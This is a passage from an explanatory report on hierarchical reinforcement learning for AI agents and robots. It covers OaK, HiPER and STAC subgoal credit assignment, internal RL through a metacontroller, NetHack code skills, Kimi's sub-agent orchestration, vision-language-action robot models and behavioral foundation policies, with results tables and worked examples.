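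OaK addresses some of the failures of earlier methods. In option-critic, all options share the task's reward, so nothing stops them from becoming redundant. In OaK, each option has its own problem to solve, which can require it to last more than one step. Discovering options is also easier to justify for an agent that runs for a long time and meets many tasks. Unlike hand-designed skills, OaK is compatible with Sutton's bitter lesson, because the programmer supplies only the procedure for making skills.

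Other difficulties get worse. Features, options, models and plans depend on one another, so learning is harder if they all keep changing. The agent could also invent endless pointless subtasks. Sutton wants it to rank its features and track which parts prove useful, but it may not be able to tell whether a feature is valuable until it has learned an option and a model for it.

According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), Sutton named two unsolved problems. The first is reliable continual learning, since ordinary deep networks can lose old knowledge or gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. The second is generating good new features from existing ones. He called the first problem the main reason he can't yet show OaK working at large scale. He thinks remedies are taking shape, including continual backprop, an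 algorithm meant to keep a network able to learn. On a later podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said forgetting was "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop.

In 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that they hope to build an agent that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. That goal emphasizes efficiency, where flat RL is weakest. But to show that OaK's hierarchy is responsible for any success, the lab would have to compare OaK with a flat agent that also learns continually and explores persistently. It would also have to count the experience OaK uses to discover its skills.

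## Can language-model agents learn with hierarchy?

Sutton's OaK agent would have to invent its subtasks from raw experience, whereas a language model has been pretrained on many descriptions of how people break jobs into steps. Ordinary RL makes little use of this knowledge. The model explores by varying one token at a time, and it may write tens of thousands of tokens, over dozens of tool calls, before it gets a single reward for the whole task. Because GRPO gives every token the same credit, an agent that handles 29 turns well and ruins the task on the 30th becomes less likely to repeat any of the 30.

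One remedy is to add a level above the token. ArCHer, a 2024 method, estimates the value of whole messages while training the model's choice of tokens within them, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). In 2026 several groups went further and trained agents to choose subgoals that last for many turns.

### Subgoals in plain text

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HiPER*, had a language model write three things at every turn: the word SWITCH or KEEP, its current subgoal, and its next action. After KEEP it copies the old subgoal, and after SWITCH it writes a new one. If the task is to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, an attempt might go like this:

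| Turn | Decision | Subgoal | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SWITCH | Find a cup | Go to the shelf |
| 2 | KEEP | Find a cup | Take the cup |
| 3 | SWITCH | Clean the cup | Go to the sink |
| 4 | KEEP | Clean the cup | Wash the cup |
| 5 | SWITCH | Put the cup away | Go to the cabinet |
| 6 | KEEP | Put the cup away | Put the cup in the cabinet |

The subgoals work like options, except that the model can write any subgoal instead of choosing from a fixed set. A single network makes the decisions at both levels.

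To assign credit, HiPER trains a second network, the critic, to make two estimates. V_high(s) is the reward to expect from state s if the agent now picks a new subgoal. V_low(s, o) is the reward to expect if it carries on with subgoal o. In its simplest form, the credit for a subgoal that lasts k turns is

subgoal credit = rewards along the way + γ^k × V_high(end) − V_high(start)

Suppose γ is 1, the only reward is 1 for finishing the task, and V_high is 0.5 at the start, 0.6 once the agent holds the cup, and 0.9 once the cup is clean. Then "Find a cup" gets a credit of 0.1, "Clean the cup" gets 0.3, and "Put the cup away" gets 0.1.

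Each action gets credit for how much it raises the expected reward within its subgoal. If V_low is 0.7 when the agent sets out to clean the cup and 0.85 when it reaches the sink, going to the sink gets a credit of 0.15. For the last action under a subgoal, the credit is V_high at the start of the next subgoal minus V_low before the action. V_high is 0.9 after the agent washes the cup, so washing it gets 0.9 − 0.85, or 0.05. Using V_high here lets later success affect the credit given to actions in earlier segments.

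The decision to switch has its own formula:

switch credit = (q − β) × (V_high(s) − V_low(s, old subgoal))

Here q is 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP, and β is the probability the model gave to SWITCH. Suppose the cup is clean, a new subgoal is worth 0.9 and more cleaning is worth 0.7. If β is 0.25, choosing SWITCH gives a signal of 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, and choosing KEEP gives −0.05. The full method also adds later changes in value, with declining weight. Peng and colleagues prove that, with an exact critic, this gives the right training signal on average, and that the credit for actions is no noisier than in the equivalent flat method. Real critics are approximate, so we can't tell from the proof how well HiPER works in practice.

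They tested it on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online store. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs, for two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model:

| Training | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 14.1 | 5.5 | 19.5 |
| PPO | 68.2 | 82.8 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 71.1 | 85.4 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
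| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 67.4 | 75.2 |
| HiPER | 95.3 | 97.4 | 71.4 | 83.3 |

HiPER is built on PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five. GiGPO is a flat method that also compares different actions taken from the same state. HiPER's lead was largest on tasks with several dependent parts. When the 7B model had to find two objects and put both away, it succeeded 95.5% of the time with HiPER and 79.2% with GiGPO. HiPER also learned faster, passing 80% on ALFWorld after about 50 training steps, while PPO and GRPO needed about 140.

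Writing down a subgoal might by itself improve an agent, so Peng and colleagues gave the flat methods HiPER's output format. On ALFWorld, this raised the 1.5B model's score with PPO from 68.2% to 81.3%. HiPER scored 14 points higher, at 95.3%, so the format and the method of assigning credit each account for about half of its gain over plain PPO. GiGPO with the format reached 91.1%, only 4.2 points below HiPER, while GRPO did not benefit from the format. Before any training, the format lowered the success rate from 8.3% to 2.9%, perhaps because such a small model has trouble following it.

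### Subgoals that last one turn

An agent that replaces its subgoal at every turn isn't using hierarchy in practice. Peng and colleagues saw frequent switching early in training and then a stable rate, and concluded that their agent had avoided this problem. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result from running HiPER's released code on a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. By the end of training, the agent was replacing a subgoal only one turn old on 55% of turns in ALFWorld and 60% in WebShop. It also kept subgoals too long, for eight turns or more, on 15% and 11% of turns, respectively.

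The cause is probably the same one that makes options collapse, because HiPER's switch credit compares choosing a subgoal afresh with continuing the current one, much as option-critic does. The formula does not depend on how long the current subgoal has lasted.

Their fix, called STAC, subtracts 0.1 from the normalized switch credit in two cases: when the agent drops a subgoal after one turn, and when it keeps one that is already at least eight turns old. The rewards, the critic and the credit for subgoals and actions stay as they were. Premature switching fell to 7% of turns in ALFWorld and 15% in WebShop, and the average subgoal lasted 4.0 and 2.9 turns. Success rates rose too:

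| Model and benchmark | HiPER | HiPER with STAC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, ALFWorld | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, WebShop | 61.4% | 69.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ALFWorld | 28.6% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, WebShop | 1.8% | 17.6% |

Each method had only three training runs, so the size of these gains is uncertain. For Qwen3 on ALFWorld, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 16 points. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues turned off two optional penalties in HiPER's code that apply to KEEP decisions, and they acknowledge that tuning one of them, or forbidding a switch after one turn, might have worked as well. STAC also added 3.9 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the benefit extends to a model used in the original HiPER study.

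STAC resembles option-critic's bonus for continuing an option, but its penalty of 0.1 may need less tuning. The team chose that value on ALFWorld with Qwen3, where values from 0.05 to 0.2 gave success rates of 90% to 91.4%, and then used it unchanged for WebShop and Llama. They roughly estimated the eight-turn limit from ALFWorld, where solved tasks had 5.6 subgoals on average and an attempt may last 50 turns, which allows about 8.9 turns per subgoal.

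### Steering a frozen network

HiPER depends on subgoals that the model can put into words, which would be of little use for coordinating the joints of a robot's legs. In December 2025, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google looked for subgoals inside the network instead, in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They used two simulated environments in which an agent had to visit colored places in a given order while avoiding walls and ignoring other colors. One was a grid world, and in the other the agent controlled the joints of a four-legged robot called the ant.

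They first trained a network to predict the next action in recordings of expert agents, using a small transformer for the grid world and a state-space model for the ant. The recordings contained no rewards and no labels showing which color an expert was heading for. A simple classifier could still read the current destination from the network's internal vectors, so the network had learned to infer goals in order to predict single steps.

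The team then checked whether they could set the goal from outside. They added a small controller near the middle of the network, which changes the vector e at that point:

e ← e + U e

At this stage, the researchers used the labels to train a separate matrix U for each destination. Switching these matrices on in the right order made the network carry out tasks that were longer than any in its training data and combined destinations in new ways. The method worked best in the middle layers, probably because the later layers turn a destination into individual movements.

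The next step was to do without labels. A further network, the metacontroller, produces a short code z, and a decoder turns the code into a matrix U. A switch β, between 0 and 1, determines how long a code lasts:

z = β × new code + (1 − β) × old code

If β is 0, the old code stays in place, and if β is 1, the new one replaces it. The metacontroller was trained to help the frozen network predict the expert's actions while passing along as little information as possible. During training, it had access to each whole recording, including what the expert did later. Although the training did not explicitly push β toward 0 or 1, β stayed near 0 for long stretches and jumped to about 1 when the expert turned to a new destination. In effect, the metacontroller had learned when a subgoal ends, which is the stopping rule of an option.

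The last step was what the paper calls internal RL. Part of the metacontroller used future steps as input, which an agent facing a new task can't see, so the team replaced that part with a policy that sees only the past. They used RL to train this policy to choose codes and kept everything else frozen. Each code stayed active until the switch fired, so a task with hundreds of joint movements could take only a handful of decisions.

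The test tasks gave a single reward, only after the agent had visited every destination in order. When the pretrained network picked its own actions, it succeeded about once in a million tries. At that rate, there is a 37% chance of no success in a million episodes, so GRPO had almost nothing to learn from. Neither GRPO nor CompILE, an earlier hierarchical method that learns skills from recordings, learned the tasks within a million episodes. Internal RL reached a high success rate in both environments.

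Another failed variant, in which the metacontroller had to issue a new code at every step, helps explain why. It succeeded fairly often at first, so exploring with codes worked, but it didn't improve with training because it still had too many decisions to assign credit to. In the 2019 experiments by Nachum and colleagues, hierarchy had helped mainly with exploration. Here the agent also needed decisions that lasted multiple steps in order to learn from its successes.

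In the other variant, the base network kept learning together with the metacontroller. The pair met their training objective, but for most settings the switch fired only once, at the start of a recording, and internal RL then almost never succeeded. A frozen network can already walk to each color, so the most useful short message is which color comes next, and a new message is needed only when the destination changes. A network that is still learning can adapt to whatever codes it receives, so the codes need not stand for destinations. Freezing also means the higher level doesn't have to learn while the lower level keeps changing.

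The result also bears on LeCun's proposals. Kobayashi and colleagues compare their metacontroller to a module in JEPA that adjusts the system for the task at hand. JEPA doesn't specify how an agent should split a task into subgoals. In these experiments, agents learned to do so partly by predicting the next action, an objective closely related to the one LeCun wants to abandon.

But the team tested only small networks, not a large language model, and the tasks were made of the kind of reusable pieces that the method is designed to find. The recordings also showed experts reaching the same destinations, so the agent only had to recombine skills, not discover them from nothing. The baselines did not include a flat agent with the persistent exploration that had matched hierarchy in 2019. Kobayashi and colleagues urge caution about the size of the advantage and suggest reasoning in language models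 as a next step. A language model might use one internal code for a whole stage of a proof, but nobody knows whether the stages of a proof separate as cleanly as walks to colored squares.

### Skills written as code

Programmers can write an agent's skills so that it doesn't have to discover them. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) does this for NetHack, a dungeon game with more than 50 levels in which a single mistake can end a run that has lasted thousands of turns. Its library, CodeHack, gives a language model 78 skills written in Python, such as exploring a level or fighting a nearby monster. Each skill is an option that can start at any time and stops when it finishes or when something unexpected happens, such as a loss of health.

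The team compared agents that could use only single game commands, only skills, or both. The averages for 14 models, without any extra training, were:

| | Commands only | Both | Skills only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress through the game | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| Deepest level reached | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

Skills cut the cost by 86%, mainly because the agent called the language model about one-fifth as often and ordinary code carried out the moves between calls. GPT-5 reached the fourth level in 84% of games with skills and 3% without them.

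Agents that could use both skills and single commands did almost as well as those with skills alone, and their performance generally dropped less when the team removed part of the skill library. In one NetHack game, a guard in a vault told GPT-5's character to drop its gold, but the library had no skill for that. After trying several other skills without success, the model used single commands to drop the gold and walk out, then went back to exploring.

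Cupiał and colleagues also trained two models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, with RL. Over the same number of updates, agents with skills alone improved their deepest level 7.2 times as much as agents with commands alone, and agents with both improved it 8.6 times as much. Each agent made the same number of decisions, but one skill can take many game steps, so the agents with skills saw more of the game. They also learned faster in wall-clock time. Even so, the best trained model averaged 5.25% progress, far from winning.

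These results show how much good skills help an agent that already has them, but not that the agent could have found them itself. They also depend on the kind of human knowledge that Sutton warns against in "The Bitter Lesson". However, language models can write Python, so an agent could in principle notice a repeated failure, write a skill to handle it and test the code. Cupiał and colleagues leave that for future work.

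### Handing subtasks to other agents

The most common form of hierarchy in commercial products is delegation. One language model, the orchestrator, splits a job into parts and gives them to sub-agents, each with its own instructions, tools and context. *SwarmBench* (2026) calls this an agent swarm if the orchestrator creates the sub-agents during the job and they can work at the same time. In *AOrchestra* (2026), delegating is one of the orchestrator's actions, alongside acting directly and finishing the task. A sub-agent is then much like an option, since it runs for many steps and returns control when done, though several sub-agents can run at once, unlike ordinary options.

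The best-documented case of training an orchestrator is Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters. Its training method, Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning, updates only the orchestrator and keeps the sub-agents frozen, as internal RL does with its base network. Because the sub-agents can't change, a better or worse result has to come from the orchestrator's decisions or from chance. InfoQ (2026) reports that Moonshot designed the method to deal with unstable training, unclear credit and "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator runs only a single agent. Serial collapse resembles the failure in which one option takes over the whole task.

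Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, a help page for the next version, lists three parts of the reward: the quality of the final result, how much work really ran in parallel, and the share of subtasks completed. Rewarding parallel work alone would encourage the orchestrator to create pointless subtasks, which Moonshot calls fake parallelism. According to *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), the company also chose training tasks that favor splitting, such as broad searches and long documents that a single agent could hardly finish within its step limit. The prompts never told the model to work in parallel, so it had to learn that from the results.

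At launch, Kimi gave the limits as 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps. Kimi's *Agent Swarm* page for the newer K3 model lists limits of 300 and 4,000, and reports a 3 to 4.5 times reduction in "critical steps" on large searches. Critical steps are those on the longest chain of work that has to happen in order. If an orchestrator takes 3 steps and five sub-agents take 20 each in parallel, the job has 23 critical steps, though all 103 steps still require computation.

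A speedup of this kind doesn't show that the agents can solve harder problems. Sub-agents can also help simply because each starts with an empty context. The K2.5 report gives some indication of how much that matters. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the model scored 60.6% as an ordinary single agent and 74.9% when the harness used a simple method to discard old context. To show that delegation itself helps on such tasks, a system with sub-agents has to beat the second score.

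### Is prompting enough?

Many agents get their hierarchy from instructions and the harness, without any hierarchical RL. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic describe how sub-agents work in their coding products, Codex and Claude Code, but don't disclose whether they trained their models to delegate. Anthropic has reported that 16 copies of Claude working in parallel built a C compiler. Zhang found no RL method that explicitly trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop in the 84 works he collected up to May 2026.

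Prompting can probably provide much of the hierarchy. The NetHack agents got most of their advantage from a list of skills in the prompt, before any training, and larger models generally made better use of it. The list multiplied the depth reached by 1.7 for Meta's Llama model with 3 billion parameters and by 3.0 for the one with 70 billion. Flat RL also seems to produce some hierarchy on its own. Peng and colleagues noticed that successful flat agents already worked in stretches, each devoted to one subgoal, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes a study in which RL improved a model's low-level procedures first and then its planning.

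Prompting can only call on skills that the model or a programmer already has, and a prompt doesn't improve with practice. Prompting is also little help when a skill has no useful description in words, as with moving the ant's joints.

It is harder to judge from the small-model results whether hierarchical RL adds much to a strong model. On ALFWorld, HiPER's lead over GiGPO shrank from 24 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 8.6 at 1.5 billion and 6.6 at 7 billion, but scores were approaching 100%, which left less room for improvement. The share of GiGPO's failures that HiPER eliminated rose from 59% to 65% and then 72%. The three models come from two generations and the figures from different studies, so they aren't a reliable basis for extrapolation. The high scores do suggest that ALFWorld is too easy to settle the question for larger models.

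| Method | What RL trains | Source of the skills | Largest model trained this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiPER | Subgoals, switching and actions | The model's own text | 7 billion parameters |
| Internal RL | The choice of internal codes | Recordings of experts | Small networks trained from scratch |
| CodeHack | The choice of skills and commands | Programmers | 8 billion parameters |
| Kimi K2.5 | The orchestrator | Frozen sub-agents | 1.04 trillion parameters |

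Only the last row involves a model near the frontier. It shows that RL can teach a very large model to delegate work, but the designers fixed the two levels in advance and the sub-agents were already competent. Nobody has published a frontier model that learned its own reusable skills through RL, or one trained by RL over codes in its middle layers. The companies that could afford the experiment may have run it, but their public documents describe how their agents are organized and include little about how the agents learned to work that way.

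## Are there reusable foundation policies yet?

A language model can delegate a subtask to a sub-agent that is already competent because it is also a language model. A robot's planner has no equivalent unless someone trains one. To fill this gap, developers would pretrain a foundation policy once on broad behavior, then reuse it for many tasks with little or no further training, much as people use one language model for letters, contracts and code. A planner could use the policy to open a drawer in an unfamiliar kitchen, for example. Each request would work like an option, but developers wouldn't have to train each option separately.

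Most robot companies try to build a foundation policy from recordings of robots at work, labeled with instructions. Some researchers instead train on unlabeled movement and specify the task afterward.

### From camera images to motor commands

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in camera images and an instruction, and outputs motor commands. Developers usually start with a model that already connects images with text. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), for example, describes a VLA that Google DeepMind built by further training Gemini 2.0 on robot data.

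RT-2, a Google model from 2023, adds movement in a simple way. Its developers divided the range of each movement into 256 steps and represented each step by a token, so the network could output a movement just as it outputs a word. If a robot's hand can move up to 10 centimeters left or right at a time, each step covers about 0.08 centimeters, and a 3-centimeter move to the right becomes step 166, counting from 0. In training, the network learns to give a high probability to the movement a human operator made in the same situation.

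Writing one token at a time is slow for a robot with many joints. π0, a 2024 model from the startup Physical Intelligence, instead produces 50 successive commands together. It starts from random numbers and refines them over ten rounds, much as a text diffusion model fills in a whole answer.

Both methods rely mainly on imitation, so they need recordings of successful work. The robot maker Apptronik collects such recordings in a building of nearly 90,000 square feet in Austin, Texas. According to Apptronik's *Welcome to Robot Park* (2026), its humanoids work there partly by remote control and partly on their own, and the data goes into Google DeepMind's models.

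### A slow planner and a fast controller

A model large enough to plan a household job is usually too slow to keep a robot's hand steady. Many humanoids therefore use a large model to plan and a small one to control movement, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) explains. The robot maker Figure presented the first version of its Helix system in February 2025. Its large model ran 7 to 9 times a second and its small one 200 times a second, or about 25 motor updates for each update of the plan.

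Google DeepMind's July 2026 system pairs a planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning"), with a VLA called Gemini Robotics 2. The planner builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash and outputs only text, according to Google DeepMind (2026). Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid puts a watering can into a green bin on a bottom shelf. If both models took part, the job might go like this:

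1. **Plan.** The planner receives the request and live video of the room, and splits the job into walking to the table, picking up the can, carrying it to the shelves and putting it in the bin.
2. **Delegate.** It calls the VLA as a software tool, with a plain-language instruction such as "pick up the watering can".
3. **Move.** The VLA turns the instruction and the camera images into commands for the legs, arms and fingers, and keeps updating them as the images change.
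4. **Check.** The planner follows the video and estimates how far the step has got. If the can slips, it can order another attempt without restarting the whole job.
5. **Move on.** When the planner judges that the robot has a firm hold on the can, it sends the next instruction.

The planner can prepare the next step while the robot is still moving. One model chooses the skill and decides when to stop it, and another carries it out. This avoids the collapsing options of earlier methods because the developers have fixed the two levels in advance, but the planner has to detect when a skill has finished.

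Judging how far a task has progressed is still difficult. In Hansen and Xu's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the planner had to sort video frames into five levels of progress, from 0–20% to 80–100%. It was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It was better at finding the moment of a particular event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. At a pouring rate of 50 milliliters a second, that error is about 48 milliliters of coffee.

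Hansen and Xu also tested the planner with a person controlling the robot remotely in place of the VLA. This helps locate failures, because if a skilled operator follows every instruction and the job still goes wrong, the fault is probably in the plan.

Plain language is a convenient link between the two models because a developer can read the instructions and swap in another VLA. But an instruction like "pick up the can" doesn't specify how hard to squeeze. Helix's large model instead passes the small one a vector, which can carry such details but is harder for people to inspect. Kobayashi and colleagues similarly used internal codes to steer their simulated ant.

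### New rooms, new objects and new bodies

Whether a policy is reusable depends on what it can do in situations its developers didn't prepare it for. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* gives separate scores for different kinds of novelty. The scores measure progress through a task, so a robot gets credit for finishing part of it:

| What was new | Average progress |
|---|---|
| Nothing (familiar tasks) | 0.83 |
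| The appearance of the scene | 0.81 |
| The wording of the instruction | 0.76 |
| The task | 0.70 |
| The movements required | 0.54 |

The 2025 model's score barely fell when appearances changed, but it fell by about a third when the task required new movements. This is probably because pretraining on images and text had taught the model what many cups look like, but very little about how to twist a lid. So the part of a VLA that comes from language models transfers well, and better than the part that is specific to robots.

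In April 2025, Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model in homes that had not contributed any training data. The robot could clean up a kitchen or bedroom, though it often made mistakes. The training data combined about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes and other places with data from other robots and the web. As the number of training locations rose to about 100, the model came to perform nearly as well as one trained in the test home itself. This is strong evidence for transfer between rooms, but the chores were similar in all of them.

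Changing the robot is harder, because the same command moves a different arm differently. Gemini Robotics 2 can control several bodies with one set of weights. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists an Apollo 2 with two kinds of hands and a two-armed Franka with a gripper. But the model was designed for those bodies from the start. Parada reports that a smaller version, On-Device 2, typically needs fewer than 200 examples and a few hours to adapt to a two-armed robot it has not controlled before.

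"Adapt" does not mean "master". Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) shows how success rates on two unfamiliar robots rose as developers supplied more hours of data per task:

| Robot | Model version | Least data | Most data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO101 | 1 | 0% | 6.7% |
| SO101 | 2 | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| Dexmate | 1 | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Dexmate | 2 | 24.4% | 75.6% |

The improvement from one version to the next is large, and it must come from better pretraining or a better model, since the new robots were introduced only after pretraining for both versions. But the tests may have been small. The SO101 figures are all multiples of 1/15 and the Dexmate figures are multiples of 1/45, which suggests as few as 15 and 45 attempts per result, respectively. With 8 successes in 15 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 75%.

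New tasks also need data. According to Parada's *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*, from June 2025, the first on-device version needed 50 to 100 demonstrations, a small number by machine learning standards.

### Sorting brackets for Mercedes-Benz

Google DeepMind announced its newest vision-language-action (VLA) model on November 10 in Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that Apollo 2 robots sorted parts for Mercedes-Benz with a 96% success rate in a pilot on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany.

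The job was kitting, which here meant picking metal brackets from bins of loose parts and putting them on trays in the order each car needs. The robot had to handle parts lying at odd angles, and it corrected gaps in the trays without help. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the models improved greatly with a few more weeks of training and lost very little performance in the factory. This shows that a general VLA can be a good starting point for a real industrial job.

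The pilot doesn't show that the robot could have done the job on request. The developers trained it for this kind of work, and Apptronik had reported in June that it was already gathering robot data at Mercedes-Benz, so the factory was probably familiar. A bracket also keeps its shape, unlike a shirt, and always goes on a tray. In one respect the pilot was a harder test than a laboratory demonstration, because the robot had to keep up with a production line.

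What a 96% success rate means depends on whether a success is one bracket or a whole tray. If it is one bracket, a robot that never fixed its mistakes would fill a tray of ten correctly only 66% of the time. If it is a whole tray, one tray in 25 needs attention. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that DeepMind's Kanishka Rao expects the last 4% to be difficult. Carolina Parada, who heads the robotics team, said developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many different things, a choice that a true foundation policy would make less necessary.

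DeepMind also tested version 2.5 on more than 200 tasks in the laboratory, including tying a bow on a gift box. Success rates were 30% to 100% higher than before, depending on the task. These gains are relative, so a doubling could mean a rise from 20% to 40% or from 45% to 90%.

### Learning to move before there is a task

Someone has to name a task before a VLA is trained. A behavioral foundation model instead learns from unlabeled movement, and the user gives it a reward or a goal later. The main method is the forward-backward representation, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021.

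It trains two networks together. The backward network, B, turns each state into a short vector. The forward network, F, takes a state s, an action a and a task code z, and outputs a vector that summarizes where the agent will spend its time if it takes that action and then acts according to z. Training adjusts both networks until the dot product of F(s, a, z) and B(s′) matches the discounted number of future visits to a state s′, relative to how common s′ is in the data.

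When a user supplies a reward r, the method computes a task code from recorded states:

z = average of r(s) × B(s)

The policy then picks the action with the highest value of

F(s, a, z) · z

This is an estimate of all the reward to come, discounted for delay. Suppose a robot stands in a doorway. Half of the recorded states are in the kitchen, where B = (1, 0), and half are in the hall, where B = (0, 1). If the user gives a reward of 1 for being in the kitchen, z is (0.5, 0). If F is (6, 2) for a step left and (2, 6) for a step right, the scores are 3 and 1, so the robot steps left. With a discount factor γ of 0.75, the weights of all future steps add up to 4. Time in the kitchen would account for 3 of that 4 after a step left, but only 1 after a step right.

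To reach a particular state instead, the user sets z to that state's B vector. Neither case requires more training, because F has already learned the consequences of acting on many different codes. This is closer to what hierarchical RL needs than a VLA is, because a planner could request a skill that has no name.

A short vector can't record everything. If B leaves out the height of the left hand, the method can't respond to a reward for raising that hand. The training experience also has to include the relevant movements.

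In December 2024 Meta released Motivo, which uses this method to control a simulated human body. Meta added recordings of human motion to make the movements look natural, and Motivo came fairly close to the performance of agents trained separately for each task. BFM-Zero, from late 2025, applied the method to a physical humanoid robot, Unitree's G1, which could copy movements, reach poses and follow new rewards without retraining. But these models use information about the body they control, not camera images, so they can't find a cup to wash.

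### Unfamiliar video games

Games offer far more recorded behavior than robots do. NitroGen, which Nvidia and several universities released in December 2025, uses 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. The researchers chose videos that show the player's controller on the screen, so software could detect which buttons the player pressed. The network learned to predict those button presses from the game image.

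On games outside the training set, NitroGen completed up to 52% more tasks than a network of the same design that started from scratch. A gain of that size would raise a 40% completion rate to 61%. Both networks trained on the new game first, so NitroGen's earlier training gave it a head start rather than the ability to play any game immediately. It also reacts only to what is on the screen and can't follow instructions or make long plans. GPT-6 Astra is almost the opposite, since it can work out the rules of an unfamiliar turn-based game but has unlimited time to think between moves. An agent for fast, unfamiliar games would need to both react quickly and work out the rules.

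### LeCun's ten-year-old

In July 2026 Yann LeCun objected that no domestic robot can match a ten-year-old, who can do a chore the first time someone asks. The published results support this claim. On its *Gemini Robotics 2.5* product page, Google DeepMind promises robots that can do a variety of tasks they haven't trained on, but its description of On-Device 2 lists tasks unlike those in training as a known limitation. Both statements can be true if robots sometimes succeed at new tasks, but LeCun's child would succeed nearly every time.

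The usual reply is that robots lack data and good hardware, not better algorithms. The hardware claim is easier to check. If a person can clear a table by operating a robot remotely, the robot's motors and hands are good enough for that task, and any failure by its own policy has another cause. Much of the training data comes from remote operation, so hardware can't be what holds robots back on the tasks in that data. It may well limit them on tasks that operators also find hard, such as those that depend on touch. Speed is a problem too, as Parada acknowledges for whole-body movement.

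The best evidence on data comes from Fanqi Lin and colleagues, who in 2024 collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. Performance with new objects in new places improved roughly as a power law in the number of objects and places seen in training, the same kind of curve that Hoffmann's team found for text. Extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. A policy trained on 1,600 demonstrations, 50 with a different object in each of 32 places, reached about 90% success. For two further tasks, four people gathered enough data in one afternoon.

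This favors the reply, because the researchers improved transfer without a new algorithm. But each policy could do only one task, and under a power law, eliminating the last few percent of failures takes many more places. If doubling the number of places cut failures by 30%, reducing the failure rate from 10% to 1% would take almost 90 times as many places.

In November 2025, the startup Generalist AI reported a scaling law that covered many tasks. Its GEN-0 model had trained on 270,000 hours of real manipulation, and the model's error in predicting the next movement on new tasks fell steadily with more data. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with 7 billion continued to improve. But a lower prediction error, like a lower loss on text, doesn't guarantee better performance. A small error at the moment of grasping can ruin a task that a larger error in midair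 might not affect.

Simulation can also produce training data. For version 2.5, Google used its language model Gemini 4 Argon to generate thousands of simulated trials from a single filmed scene, as Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) describes. It also added 5,000 hours of manipulation data that includes touch. If simulation can supply the variety that Lin's team had to collect by hand, the data shortage may end without a new algorithm.

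Children still make it hard to blame the data alone. A child awake for 14 hours a day has about 51,000 waking hours by the age of ten, less than a fifth of what GEN-0 trained on. Those hours are richer, with touch, balance and the freedom to try things, and evolution has given the child a head start. More data may produce a robot that can do the chore on the first request, which would satisfy someone who wants the table cleared. But the robot would have needed much more practice at handling objects than a ten-year-old, so it would not satisfy someone who, like Chollet, measures intelligence by how little practice it takes to learn a skill.

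## Do images, video and world models supply what text lacks?

Some people think robots need so much more practice than children because AI systems learn from the wrong material. They have two different proposals. The milder one is to keep the language model and add images, sound and video to its training data. Yann LeCun proposes to stop predicting tokens and train a world model instead. Someone can believe that video is essential and still expect an ordinary transformer to learn from it.

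### How a picture becomes tokens

A transformer works on lists of vectors, so a developer has to turn a photograph into vectors, usually by cutting it into squares. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares of 14 by 14, gives a 16-by-16 grid, or 256 tokens. Each square holds 588 numbers (196 pixels with three color values each), and a learned matrix converts them into a vector as long as a word's. Some models instead match each square to an entry in a fixed codebook, so the network can predict pictures symbol by symbol.

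To process sound, software measures the strength of each pitch in successive short slices. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni produces one token for every 80 milliseconds of audio, or 750 for a minute of speech. At one frame per second and 256 tokens per frame, a minute of video takes 15,360 tokens. An hour takes 921,600, nearly the whole context of a model that accepts a million.

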